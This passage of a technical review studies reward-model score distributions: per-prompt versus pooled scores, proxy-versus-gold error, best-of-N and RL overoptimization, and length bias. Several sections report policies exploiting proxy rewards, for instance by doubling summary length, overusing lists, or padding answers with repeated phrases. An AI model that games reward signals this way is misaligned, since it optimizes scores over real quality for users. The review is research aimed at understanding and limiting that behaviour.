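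Another test replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction before scoring. The between-prompt shares remained substantial, presumably because responses to the same prompt resemble each other in topic, length and style. But on HelpSteer, the correlation between a prompt's mean score and its mean human rating fell from 0.40–0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15.

To test whether the differences in level help more than they hurt, the researchers removed them. They used two small chat models to generate twelve reference responses to each HelpSteer prompt, then subtracted the references' mean score from the scores of the prompt's four rated responses. The subtraction doesn't change the order of responses to the same prompt. They then selected the top 30% of the pool, 454 responses, with and without the subtraction.

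| Reward model | Part of the selection replaced | Mean rating of responses removed | Mean rating of responses added | Change in mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 50% | 3.31 | 2.65 | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 3.24 | 2.71 | −0.26 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 38% | 3.15 | 2.76 | −0.15 |
| URM-8B | 31% | 3.27 | 2.79 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 28% | 3.30 | 2.84 | −0.13 |
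| DPA-Mistral-7B | 23% | 3.21 | 2.92 | −0.07 |

The subtraction made selection worse for all six models. It eliminated about three quarters of the advantage over random selection for Skywork-Reward-V2 and about a seventh for DPA. The three models at the top of the table were trained on comparisons, which did not constrain each prompt's score level, but the levels still carried information about quality. This is probably because the features that make one response better than another, such as following every instruction, raise scores on all prompts.

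Subtracting the reference mean also removes real differences in response quality between prompts, along with any arbitrary constant. If a prompt is easy, the reference responses will be good too, and subtracting their high mean penalizes good answers to that prompt. The experiment therefore shows that the levels contain more useful information than error for this selection, though the error may still be large. When only a fraction of the reference mean was subtracted, the best fraction, chosen on separate prompts, was zero for nearly every model.

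On IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, the subtraction also lowered the pass rate of the selected responses, by 6 to 11 percentage points. On news summaries, it lowered quality for five of the six models, though not always by a clear margin. On HelpSteer2, subtracting the score of the other response to the same prompt slightly raised the correlation with human ratings for four of the six models, but a similar subtraction on HelpSteer lowered it for all six. This difference fits the shares for human ratings, since score levels can only help if quality differs consistently between prompts.

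In a further experiment, the researchers trained models on HelpSteer with each prompt's correct mean rating, with mean ratings shuffled between prompts, or with no target for the mean. At 1.7 billion parameters, the responses selected across prompts had an average rating of 3.35 with correct means and 3.23 with either shuffled means or no target. The models with no target were the best at ranking responses to the same prompt, with 76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3% for correct means, so accuracy within prompts is a poor guide to how well a model selects responses across prompts.

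### Pooled scores on RewardBench

Pooled histograms of reward scores date back at least to RewardBench, an early benchmark for reward models. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, plotted the scores that various models gave to the better and worse responses in its 2,985 pairs. They expected models with a single-number output to give scores close to a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which they considered desirable for reinforcement learning. This was normally not the case. Few models had Gaussian scores, fewer had scores centered on zero, and none had both. (The paper's plots for the first 42 models, although captioned as distributions of scores, show accuracies.)

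Training on comparisons doesn't set a zero point or a fixed unit for the scores, so it gives no reason to expect a standard Gaussian. The benchmark mixes chat, safety, mathematics and code, and its responses include deliberately buggy programs and refusals. Even if a reward model's scores were Gaussian on each prompt, the pooled scores would be Gaussian only if the spread were the same for every prompt and the prompts' score levels were Gaussian. The histograms from 2024 show that pooled scores came in many shapes, but they give little information about the tails for any one prompt.

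Score levels can also shift between datasets. In *Poolwise*, a score cutoff that kept 30% of the responses to one half of HelpSteer's prompts kept 46% to 60% of the responses in HelpSteer2 for five of the six models.

### Heavier tails from unequal spreads

Take again the example of two equally common types of prompt whose scores are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 3. The pooled variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The average fourth power of a Gaussian score is 3σ⁴, so the pooled average is 3 × (1 + 81)/2 = 123. The excess kurtosis is then

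123/5² − 3 = 1.92.

Scores more than four pooled standard deviations above the mean are about 23 times as common as they would be under a Gaussian with the same variance. Nearly all of them come from the wider type.

If the scores for each prompt are Gaussian with the same mean, the pooled scores have an excess kurtosis of 3 × (variance of σ²)/(mean of σ²)², where σ² is the variance of a prompt's scores. The excess kurtosis is zero only if all prompts have the same spread.

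Differences in level can hide this effect. If the levels are Gaussian, unrelated to the spreads, and make up a share S of the total variance, they multiply the excess kurtosis by (1 − S)². With S = 0.5, a typical value for the reward models above, an excess kurtosis of 1.92 drops to 0.48. The raw pool then looks nearly Gaussian, and subtracting each prompt's mean makes its tails look heavier.

With only two types, the far tail is still Gaussian, because it is the tail of the wider type. But a continuous range of spreads can produce a power law. If 3/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom across prompts, the pooled scores follow a Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The chance that a pooled score exceeds a large t is then about 1.1/t³, even though each prompt's scores are Gaussian.

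Per-prompt fits and tail estimates avoid this problem but need many responses to each prompt. Dividing each prompt's deviations by their standard deviation before pooling would also remove the effect, but it too needs enough responses. With four responses per prompt, as in HelpSteer, no standardized score can exceed 1.5, so any tail would disappear.

### Reward variance and the speed of training

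In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how the spread of scores affects training. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores given to a policy's responses to one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random responses, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores does not change it.

Their main theorem concerns training with policy-gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least a constant times V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance averaged over the training prompts. Cutting V by a factor of eight therefore doubles this minimum time. Low variance slows training because, when a policy's likely responses all score nearly the same, small changes to its parameters barely change the average score. The proof shows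 that this flatness can't disappear quickly during training.

The bound applies however accurate the reward model is. To demonstrate this, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM as the gold reward and trained five proxies on different mixtures of data. They made a sixth reward model by shrinking the gaps between gold scores without changing their order, so it ranked every pair correctly. But on a common scale, its reward variance was only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the trained proxies. The researchers then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with each reward.

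Gold reward rose much more slowly under the perfectly accurate reward model than under less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, one proxy raised gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself, which had a variance of 0.26. After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in proxy reward and 0.83 with the gain in gold reward. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28 with the gain in gold reward. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, and the negative correlation is partly due to including one designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. With longer training, gold reward leveled off sooner under the proxies and could fall.

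High variance in a reward model's scores doesn't guarantee good training results. Among four public reward models tested on several language models, RM-Gemma-2B always had the highest variance, and training with it raised its own score the most. But it was inaccurate, and training with it didn't give the highest gold reward. Variance also depends on the language model being trained, so the best reward model for one can be a poor choice for another.

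The variances in these experiments are averages over prompts, so they do not show how much the spread of proxy scores differs from prompt to prompt. *Poolwise* contains some indirect evidence for gold rewards. On IFEval, all six responses passed the check for 218 of the 541 prompts and all six failed for another 54, so half of the prompts had no observed spread in gold reward. On HelpSteer, 57 of the 378 prompts had four responses with identical ratings.

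### Theories with one spread for all prompts

The bound σ√(2K) on the gain in score at KL divergence K has a single σ, as does the law that Aouad and colleagues derived for the amount of training data. If the spread varies, the bound applies to each prompt separately, with that prompt's σ and K. Averaging over prompts and using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

average gain ≤ √(2 × average K × average σ²).

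The familiar form therefore still holds for the average over prompts, as long as σ is the root mean square of the within-prompt standard deviations. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 3, σ is 2.24, which is more than twice the narrow type's standard deviation and about a quarter below the wide type's. Best-of-N uses the same N for every prompt, so its average gain in proxy score depends on the plain average of the standard deviations, which is 2.

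Using the standard deviation of the pooled scores is a larger mistake. It includes the differences in level between prompts, which no policy can exploit because it doesn't choose its prompts. With between-prompt shares of 0.34 to 0.64, the pooled value is 1.2 to 1.7 times the correct one, so the bound still holds but is looser than it needs to be.

Kwa and colleagues' theorem about heavy tails is more sensitive to pooling. If the prompts whose pooled scores follow Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom were treated as one prompt, the theorem's construction would raise the average score by about 15 points for a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. But each prompt's scores are Gaussian and the average σ² is 3, so the real gain can't exceed √(2 × 0.15 × 3), or 0.95 points. A heavy tail in pooled scores is therefore not enough to show that a KL penalty will fail.

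Differences in score level and spread between prompts don't affect best-of-N within a prompt, because it uses only the order of the scores. However, pooling scores across prompts can make best-of-N look harmful when it isn't. Suppose gold reward has a standard deviation of 1 on both types of prompt. On the narrow type the proxy equals the gold reward, and on the wide type it adds independent Gaussian noise with variance 8. In the pool, the expected gold reward is 0.70 at a proxy score of 1 and 0.87 at 1.5, but only 0.47 at 3, because most responses with scores that high come from the noisy prompts. This rise and fall looks like overoptimization, but on every prompt a higher proxy score means a higher expected gold reward, so drawing more samples always helps.

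## Proxy scores compared with gold scores

Pooling can create the appearance of overoptimization, but it can't explain every case. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall under best-of-N, which compares only responses to the same prompt. So on some prompts, the highest-scoring responses must have been worse than those just below them. The kind of error that causes this is hard to measure, partly because error can reasonably be defined in two ways.

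### Two definitions of error

A researcher can give proxy and gold scores a common zero by subtracting each score's average for the prompt. Choosing a common unit is harder because it requires assuming a particular model of the error.

The additive assumption so far, which statisticians call classical error, is proxy = gold + noise, where the noise is independent of the gold reward. The alternative, called Berkson error, is gold = proxy + noise, where the noise is independent of the proxy score. Berkson error describes a reward model whose score is already the best guess of the gold reward.

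For example, suppose the proxy and gold scores are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.6, and the gold scores have a standard deviation of 1. The rows below all describe the same reward model and responses, and differ only in the unit of the proxy score.

| How the analyst sets the unit | Standard deviation of the proxy | Expected gold reward at a proxy score of 3 | Expected error at a proxy score of 3 |
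|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy = gold + noise | 1.67 | 1.08 | 1.92 |
| Equal standard deviations | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.20 |
| Gold = proxy + noise | 0.60 | 3.00 | 0 |

A score of 3 is fairly common in the top row and extremely rare in the bottom row. A response three proxy standard deviations above the mean has an expected gold reward of 1.8 in every row, so best-of-N gives the same result whichever definition is used. If the scores are Gaussian, no amount of data can show which definition is correct.

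A gold curve that turns down rules out gold = proxy + noise. Under that definition, the average gold reward equals the proxy score at every level, however skewed or heavy-tailed the noise is, so overoptimization can't happen. Aouad and colleagues make this assumption in the proofs behind the √(log M) law. Their proxy equals the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so every policy's average gold reward equals its average proxy score. Their theory explains why limited data slow the gains, but not why gold reward would fall.

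### What the gold and proxy curves reveal

Gao and colleagues started from a GPT-3 language model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned to follow instructions, and optimized it against proxies of different sizes. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold reward closely follows

d × (α − βd) for best-of-N,

d × (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

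where α and β depend on the reward model and the method. They chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it on a run with N up to 60,000.

If proxy scores are roughly Gaussian, the best of N scores lies about 1.3 × d standard deviations above the mean for every N from 2 to 60,000. Under the best-of-N formula, gold reward is then an inverted parabola in the proxy score. If proxy and gold scores were jointly Gaussian, the curve would be nearly straight and β would be close to zero, so β measures how far scores at the top of the range depart from a joint Gaussian distribution.

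The formula also gives the average error of the selected responses. If the proxy score rises by a × d, the error is

(a − α) × d + βd².

Gao and colleagues attribute the term (a − α) × d to ordinary independent noise. The βd² term, which eventually dominates, needs another explanation.

Splitting the error this way depends on the unit of the scores. Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy so that differences between its scores best predicted graded labels from the gold model. This roughly satisfies the definition gold = proxy + noise, at least for ordinary pairs of responses. If those labels and the plotted gold scores share a unit, Gaussian noise should hardly separate the proxy and gold curves, and any large gap between them means that the proxy overestimates the gold scores of its top responses more than those of ordinary ones.

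The error at a given proxy score also depends on the optimization method. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores than best-of-N did, but its gold reward peaked higher. The policy's size mattered much less. With the same 12-million-parameter proxy, policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters had nearly the same gap, and their gold rewards peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

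All these results are averages. The average gold reward at every N determines the calibration curve and the average error at each rank, but not how individual errors spread around that average. The top responses could all be slightly worse than expected, or a few could be much worse. Gao and colleagues did not publish a histogram of the errors or their variance. Their fits to the average proxy scores were also too low at high KL divergence. Either a proxy tail heavier than a Gaussian's or a poorly chosen formula would cause this.

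In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues plotted similar pairs of curves for 0.6-billion-parameter proxies trained on 600, 4,800, 38,400 and 300,000 comparisons, with exact and noisy labels. They divided gold gains by one fixed standard deviation and each proxy's gains by that proxy's own standard deviation. This scaling resembles the one in the middle row of the table, where harmless Gaussian noise alone produces a gap equal to 40% of the proxy gain. The size of the gap therefore does not measure overoptimization, though a falling gold curve is a warning sign in any unit.

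### From a falling curve to dependent errors

Kwa and colleagues attribute the decline in gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed to dependence between error and quality, because under their theorem gold reward can grow without limit when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. They suggest that optimizing a policy toward high error may activate features of the reward model that people dislike.

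The argument has a gap because the theorem describes only the limit of ever stronger optimization. Gold reward can fall as optimization increases toward that limit, even if errors are independent and light-tailed. Suppose gold reward is a standard Gaussian and the error is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5, except that one response in 100, regardless of quality, gets an extra 5 points on its proxy score. The expected gold reward is then 2.1 at a proxy score of 3, about 0 at a score of 5, and 1.6 at a score of 7.

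Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts. A bump this large would have put about 160 of them far above the rest, and the plots show no such group. They could have missed a much rarer bump. But the recovery at higher scores doesn't fit the parabola that Gao and colleagues tested up to N = 60,000, so bumps don't convincingly explain Gao and colleagues' results.

If the error is independent of quality and its density has a concave logarithm, as Gaussian, uniform and exponential densities do, the expected gold reward never falls as the proxy score rises, whatever the distribution of quality. So if the expected gold reward does fall with errors of this kind, the errors must depend on quality.

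Error that depends on response quality doesn't always make the gold curve turn down. Suppose the reward model overrates bad responses and underrates good ones, but still gives better responses higher scores on average. If the noise around those averages is Gaussian with a constant spread, the gold curve can't turn down. With Gaussian noise, the curve can decline only if better responses receive lower scores on average over some range of quality, or if the spread of the error changes with quality.

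### When the spread depends on quality

The counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, introduced earlier, depends on the spread, because only responses with quality between −1 and 1 have any error. They focused on the limit of very high scores, but the example also produces overoptimization at ordinary scores. The expected gold reward peaks at about 0.91 for a proxy score of 1.7, drops to 0.29 at a score of 4, and then rises very slowly. Under best-of-N, average gold reward reaches about 0.6 near N = 6 and falls to about 0.35 by N = 50, which loses almost half of the gain.

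Gui and colleagues generalized this result to quality with an upper and a lower limit. If the error is Gaussian with a mean of zero and its spread varies with quality, the average gold reward of best-of-N converges to the quality level at which the spread is widest, even if that level is below average. To reach a high score s, a response of quality r needs an error of s − r, and the logarithm of the probability of such an error is roughly

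−(s − r)² / (2σ(r)²).

A difference in spread changes this expression in proportion to s², while a difference in quality changes it only in proportion to s, so the difference in spread has the larger effect when s is large enough.

The score at which a wider error outweighs lower quality depends on how much wider the error is. Suppose good responses have quality 1 and an error with standard deviation 1, while bad responses have quality 0 and an error with a larger standard deviation. The table gives the score above which a bad response is more likely to land than a good one.

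| Standard deviation of the error for bad responses | Score at which bad responses take over | Share of good responses above that score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 16% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2.3% |
| 1.1 | 11 | about 1 in 10²³ |

A 10% difference in spread would never matter in practice, while a 50% difference would matter within a few dozen samples. Knowing that the spread varies with quality is therefore not very useful without measuring how much it varies.

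Dependence can also be harmless or even helpful. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) put proxy and gold rewards on a common scale from −1 to 1 and analyzed a simplified form of policy-gradient training. They proved that training can stall for a long time around mediocre responses that the policy already produces often. Training on a proxy that underrates these responses can therefore raise gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. Errors on responses that the initial policy almost never produces have little effect in their analysis, although best-of-N with a large N searches for such rare responses.

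### Errors related to length

Response length is the best-documented feature that reward models favor. *PIKA* (2025), which builds training data for chat models, scored five responses to each of 5,000 prompts and found a correlation of 0.31 between length and reward score. The longest response scored highest on 30.8% of the prompts, compared with the 20% expected if length made no difference. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.369 for an 8-billion-parameter reward model from AllenAI and 0.267 for one from Skywork. A correction meant to remove the length bias raised the AllenAI model's correlation to 0.441.

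These correlations between length and score don't establish a correlation between length and error, because longer answers may be better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which weakening the link between length and reward lowered the reward model's accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response. To show that part of the link is error, researchers need a separate measure of how much people value length.

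*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) examines summaries of Reddit posts. In its human preference data, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones. Reinforcement learning against the average score of five reward models doubled the length of the summaries, making them far longer than those the annotators had preferred. It also doubled their overlap with the original post, measured as the longest shared sequence of characters.

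The evidence is even clearer for a dialogue assistant. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data were formatted as lists, so the annotators showed no overall preference for lists. Yet training raised the share of lists in the assistant's responses to about 50% with three of the five reward models and with their average. Some of these lists may have been useful, but the preference data don't seem to justify a sixfold increase.

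*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) shows that label errors can do more harm when they are linked to response length, even at the same error rate. The researchers reversed some of the correctness labels on responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, and measured how well the resulting training update agreed with the update from correct labels, with 1 meaning full agreement. Reversing a random 20% of labels left the agreement at 1.011, which is 1 within estimation error. Reversing the labels of the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses, again 20% in total, cut it to 0.287. Reversing 31% in this way cut it to −0.129, so training would have pushed the model in the wrong direction.

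Random errors cancel out over many prompts, but errors that favor the same feature on every prompt add up. The same experiment gives some reassurance about actual reward models. The one the researchers tested had an agreement of 0.982, so very little of its error on these responses consistently favored the same feature.

### Errors that reward models share

If several reward models make the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it. Eisenstein and colleagues studied this by training 25 reward models for each task and size. They pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in their random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. They also added a term to the training loss that keeps scores centered near zero, so that the models' scores would be comparable. On ordinary test data, the 25 models had almost the same accuracy. The researchers then used one model to select the best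 of N responses and scored the selected response with the others.

The table uses their results for the largest models, which have 3 billion parameters. It shows the selected response's gain over a single random response, as scored by the model that selected it, and the share of this gain that also appeared in the other models' scores.

| Task | N | Gain according to the selecting model | Confirmed by models with the same pretraining | Confirmed by models with different pretraining |
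|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 2 | 0.64 | 90% | 76% |
| Summaries | 8 | 1.48 | 89% | 76% |
| Summaries | 64 | 2.21 | 89% | 76% |
| Dialogue | 2 | 0.55 | 90% | 82% |
| Dialogue | 8 | 1.28 | 89% | 82% |
| Dialogue | 32 | 1.71 | 89% | 81% |

The shares barely change with N. If the scores were jointly Gaussian, the confirmed share would equal the correlation between two models at every N, so disagreements between these reward models look much like Gaussian noise up to N = 64. For the two smaller model sizes, though, the share confirmed across different pretraining runs fell by 2 to 3.5 points over the same range, which is a slight sign of extra disagreement at high scores.

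For summaries, about 24% of the apparent gain at N = 64 is therefore specific to the selecting model or its pretraining. The remaining 76% is a mixture of real quality and errors common to all the models. These scores can't separate the two, so the true share of error could be much higher than 24%.

Averaging several reward models reduces only the errors they don't share. If half of the error variance is common to all of them, averaging five models still leaves 60% of the variance, and adding more can't bring it below 50%. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, averaging helped but did not solve the problem. They trained summarization policies against the smallest reward models and scored them with a larger one. As they weakened the KL penalty from λ = 0.1 to 0.01, the larger model's score fell from −0.40 to −1.78 for policies trained with a single reward model, and from −0.37 to −0.82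 for those trained with the average of five models from different pretraining runs.

The judge can also share errors with the proxy. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones. Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimization when they instead used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those data. Gao and colleagues say their own setup has the same problem and gives only a lower bound on overoptimization. They expect the underestimate to get worse as the proxy approaches the size of the gold model.

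Using unrelated models may not fully solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of language models on questions that both answered incorrectly. The two gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in a collection of 349 models and 60% in another of 71, about double the baseline or more. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors. These were ordinary language models rather than reward models, but developers build reward models from them. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the covariance of evaluators' errors directly, on responses that the optimized policy can reach, instead of assuming that models from different companies fail independently.

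### Reward models that predict their own uncertainty

Some reward models output a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. If their predictions are right, the spread of the error differs from response to response. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, trained a model that turns random noise into a reward, so repeated runs on the same response produce a sample of possible rewards. They compared these samples with repeated human ratings of helpfulness on a scale of 0 to 4. The predicted distribution had several peaks for 37.6% of the responses whose ratings differed by at most 1 point, 55.5% of those whose ratings differed by 2 or more, and 63.2% of those that received both low and high ratings.

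The predicted shape therefore varies with the response and partly follows human disagreement. But annotator disagreement is different from proxy score error. Annotators may disagree about a response whose average rating the model predicts perfectly, or they may all dislike a response that the model overrates.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the distributions help identify wrong decisions. When they discarded the 30% of decisions that the model was least sure of, accuracy on the rest rose by an average of 2.8 percentage points across five sets of questions with checkable answers. This is weaker evidence that the spread varies than it seems, because the model is unsure whenever the distributions of two responses overlap, and they overlap more when the average scores are close, even if every response has the same spread.

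Another experiment in the same paper isolates the spread better. It ranked responses by the mean score minus 0.4 standard deviations, which can change the order only if the standard deviation differs between responses. With 32 candidates, average performance rose from 57.64% to 57.80%. Every reported change was an improvement, but none exceeded 0.4 points. The predicted spread carries some information about error, but apparently not much.

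*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) estimated a Gaussian variance for each response, designed to be larger for responses unlike the training data. The proxy had only 70 million parameters. After long training against it, a language model filled its answers with phrases such as "quality and quality", and one such answer received 7.1 from the proxy and −0.9 from the gold model. The two scores have different units, so subtracting them does not give the error. In best-of-N, subtracting a penalty based on the estimated variance reduced overoptimization, and the penalty grew at high KL divergence. The larger penalty suggests that errors spread more widely among the responses that strong selection favors, although the variance is the reward model's estimate and not a measured error.

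### The missing measurement

No one seems to have published a histogram of proxy-minus-gold errors for a language reward model, or reported the errors' skewness or their variance at different levels of gold reward. Researchers usually assume a distribution instead. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026), for example, gives each prompt its own offset, scale and noise level. Its main analysis assumes uniform noise and an extension assumes Gaussian noise, but both assume the same spread for good and bad responses to a prompt. The counterexample by Kwa and colleagues shows that a lot can depend on this assumption of equal spread.

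The data to test it already exist. Aouad and colleagues have gold and proxy scores for about a million responses to 128 prompts, and Yang and colleagues sampled 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Either team could sort the responses to each prompt by gold reward, divide them into ten equal groups, and compare the standard deviation of the proxy scores in each group. The ratio of two of these standard deviations doesn't depend on the proxy's zero or unit, so the test would avoid the calibration problem.

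## Scores of correct and incorrect answers to mathematics problems

The spread of proxy scores at different levels of gold reward is easiest to compare when the gold reward has only two levels, as it does for mathematics problems with a known final answer. An experimenter can sample thousands of responses to one problem, check each final answer, and plot the proxy scores of correct and incorrect responses separately. All correct responses have the same gold reward, so any variation in their proxy scores counts as error. The same is true of incorrect responses.

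Because the check covers only correctness, a response with a small mistake in the last line gets the same label as gibberish. Some of the variation in scores that looks like error may therefore reflect real differences in quality between responses.

Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring correct response scores higher than the highest-scoring incorrect one. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a mathematics question from the MMLU-Pro benchmark that Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, answered correctly 30% of the time. In a pool of 1,400 responses, the scores that the reward model ArmoRM gave to correct and incorrect answers overlapped, and best-of-N stayed below 80% accuracy even at large N. Among 500 mathematics questions from the benchmark, best-of-64 had a success rate between 10% and 90% on about 175.

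### Two-humped distributions

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, plotted reward model scores for nine randomly chosen problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. A chat model from the open Tülu 3 family wrote 1,024 responses to each problem, and the family's 8-billion-parameter reward model scored them. The scores formed two humps, which Faria and Smith fitted with a mixture of two Gaussians with different means and variances. They report the same pattern for all three reward models they used.

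They suspect that the humps come from Bradley–Terry training, which pushes the scores of preferred and rejected responses apart. But such training doesn't produce two humps by itself. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) derives the ideal score when each preferred response is the best of N and each rejected one is an independent draw. This score is the logarithm of the factor by which best-of-N selection changes the response's probability, plus a constant for the prompt. If no single response is very common, a response at quantile u scores a constant plus (N − 1) × log u. Quantiles are uniformly distributed, so these scores have one peak, at the top, and an exponential tail below it.

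Scores are more likely to form two peaks if the training labels have two levels. Faria and Smith trained one of their reward models on pairs of answers chosen by whether they were correct. If every correct answer is labeled as better than every incorrect one, the loss keeps falling as the scores of the two groups move apart. The Tülu 3 reward model was trained on general preferences, so this explanation fits it less well.

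Faria and Smith use the central limit theorem to explain why each hump looks Gaussian, arguing that a neural network's output is a sum of billions of random variables. The theorem requires terms that are not too strongly dependent, but the terms computed from a single response all depend on the same text. Later measurements on GSM8K are also evidence against this explanation, because the scores of correct answers were strongly skewed for five of six reward models, with a skewness between −1.6 and −0.98.

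Faria and Smith did not label the upper and lower humps by correctness, and their accuracy figures show that the scores do not cleanly separate correct answers from incorrect ones. With 1,024 responses per problem, choosing the most common answer was right on 86.3% of GSM8K problems, while choosing the highest-scoring response was right on only 74.3%. So on at least 12% of the problems, the most common answer was correct but an incorrect response scored highest. Either the humps mix correct and incorrect answers on these problems, or the lower hump is wide enough that its highest scores exceed those in the upper hump.

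### Means and variances by correctness

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, by Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, reports scores separately for correct and incorrect answers. The researchers used an existing collection with 10,000 responses to each problem. It has 2,878 problem and language model pairs, covering GSM8K, the competition problems of MATH, formal proofs and programming contests. The researchers scored all the responses with six reward models: four from Skywork's V2 series, one from AllenAI, and one called RAMO.

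The table gives their means and variances for three sets of responses, with correct answers before the slash and incorrect answers after it.

| Reward model | GSM8K, Llama-3-8B: mean | GSM8K, Llama-3-8B: variance | MATH, Llama-3-8B: mean | MATH, Llama-3-8B: variance | MATH, Pythia-12B: mean | MATH, Pythia-12B: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMO | −2.8 / −4.0 | 0.49 / 1.4 | −2.1 / −3.2 | 2.0 / 4.3 | −5.4 / −7.3 | 3.7 / 6.9 |
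| AllenAI | 0.42 / −0.86 | 0.37 / 1.3 | −0.07 / −1.0 | 0.87 / 1.8 | −3.8 / −5.3 | 2.3 / 2.5 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 11 / 5.7 | 22 / 28 | 18 / 11 | 53 / 74 | 0.29 / −6.1 | 42 / 48 |
| Skywork Qwen 1.7B | 4.2 / 1.1 | 1.9 / 5.3 | 6.1 / 3.4 | 3.7 / 8.1 | −0.93 / −4.2 | 9.6 / 11 |
| Skywork Qwen 4B | 11 / 7.8 | 1.9 / 6.3 | 17 / 11 | 35 / 22 | 5.3 / 1.2 | 17 / 15 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 6.4 / 2.5 | 2.2 / 7.5 | 8.3 / 4.7 | 7.1 / 12 | −0.78 / −5.2 | 19 / 20 |

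Correct answers have a higher mean score than incorrect answers in all 18 cases, and a smaller variance in 16. The two exceptions are both for Skywork's 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, on the two sets of MATH responses. On GSM8K, this model's scores for incorrect answers have more than three times the variance of its scores for correct ones.

The difference in spread varies a great deal. On GSM8K, the standard deviation of scores for incorrect answers is 1.7 to 1.9 times that for correct answers with five of the six reward models and 1.1 times with the sixth. On the MATH responses from Pythia-12B, a much weaker language model, the ratio is only 1.03 to 1.07 for four of the reward models.

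Yano and colleagues don't specify whether these figures are averages over problems or come from pooled scores. If the scores were pooled, the figures also reflect differences in difficulty between problems. The researchers separately counted how often the pattern occurs on individual problems. Correct answers had the higher mean in 88.9% of cases. In 70.8%, correct answers had the higher mean and incorrect answers had the larger variance. Incorrect answers had the larger variance in about 80% of cases overall, including those where they also had the higher mean.

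This is direct evidence that the error, measured against correctness, is heteroscedastic, which contradicts the assumption of constant variance. The spread is wider for the worse responses, which is the harmful case in the general result that Gui and colleagues proved.

The table also suggests that two peaks are not typical. A mixture of two Gaussians has a single peak, whatever the proportions, if the means differ by at most twice the smaller standard deviation. By this test, 14 of the 18 cases would have one peak. The other four are on GSM8K, which Faria and Smith also used. If the figures come from pooled scores, though, the peaks on individual problems could be more distinct than the table implies.

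### Which distributions fit

Yano and colleagues fitted nine distributions to the scores of Pythia-12B's answers to each MATH problem, treating correct and incorrect answers separately. They then ran an Anderson–Darling test, which measures how far a sample departs from a fitted distribution, with extra weight on the tails. The table shows the share of problems that passed for two of the Skywork models and seven of the distributions.

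| Scores | Gaussian | Student's t | Skew-normal | Generalized normal | Johnson SU | Laplace | Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.7B, correct | 45% | 44% | 65% | 60% | 59% | 23% | 15% |
| Qwen 1.7B, incorrect | 23% | 27% | 43% | 45% | 40% | 0% | 8% |
| Qwen 8B, correct | 41% | 42% | 56% | 62% | 54% | 22% | 14% |
| Qwen 8B, incorrect | 9% | 9% | 41% | 28% | 41% | 2% | 16% |

The Gaussian fails to fit the scores on most problems, especially for incorrect answers. Student's t, which can only make the tails heavier than a Gaussian's, does hardly any better. The skew-normal does much better, so asymmetry accounts for much of the Gaussian's poor fit. The generalized normal also does much better. It is symmetric, but its tails can be lighter or heavier than a Gaussian's. Since heavier tails alone barely help, many of these distributions probably have flatter peaks and thinner tails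 than a Gaussian. The Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails on both sides, fits worst or nearly worst, and none of these comparisons suggests heavy tails.

The researchers also compared the fits by AIC and BIC, two measures of fit that penalize extra parameters. Lower values are better. For correct answers scored by the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average AIC was 910 for the skew-normal and Johnson SU distributions, 920 for the Gaussian and 950 for the Gumbel. The paper rounds the values to two significant digits, which hides most other differences.

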